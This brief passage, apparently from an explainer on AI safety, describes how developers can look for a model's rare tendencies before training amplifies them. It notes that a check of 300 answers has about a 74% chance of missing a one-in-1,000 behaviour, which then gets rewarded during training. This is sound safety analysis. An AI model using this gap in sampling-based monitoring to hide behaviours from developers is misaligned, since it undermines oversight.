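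This gives developers a way to learn about a model's tendencies before training brings them out, but they have to know which behaviours to look for and find them while they are rare. A check of 300 answers has about a 74% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 answers. Such a behaviour would spread slowly at first, but a long training run samples far more than 300 answers and can reward it each time it appears.
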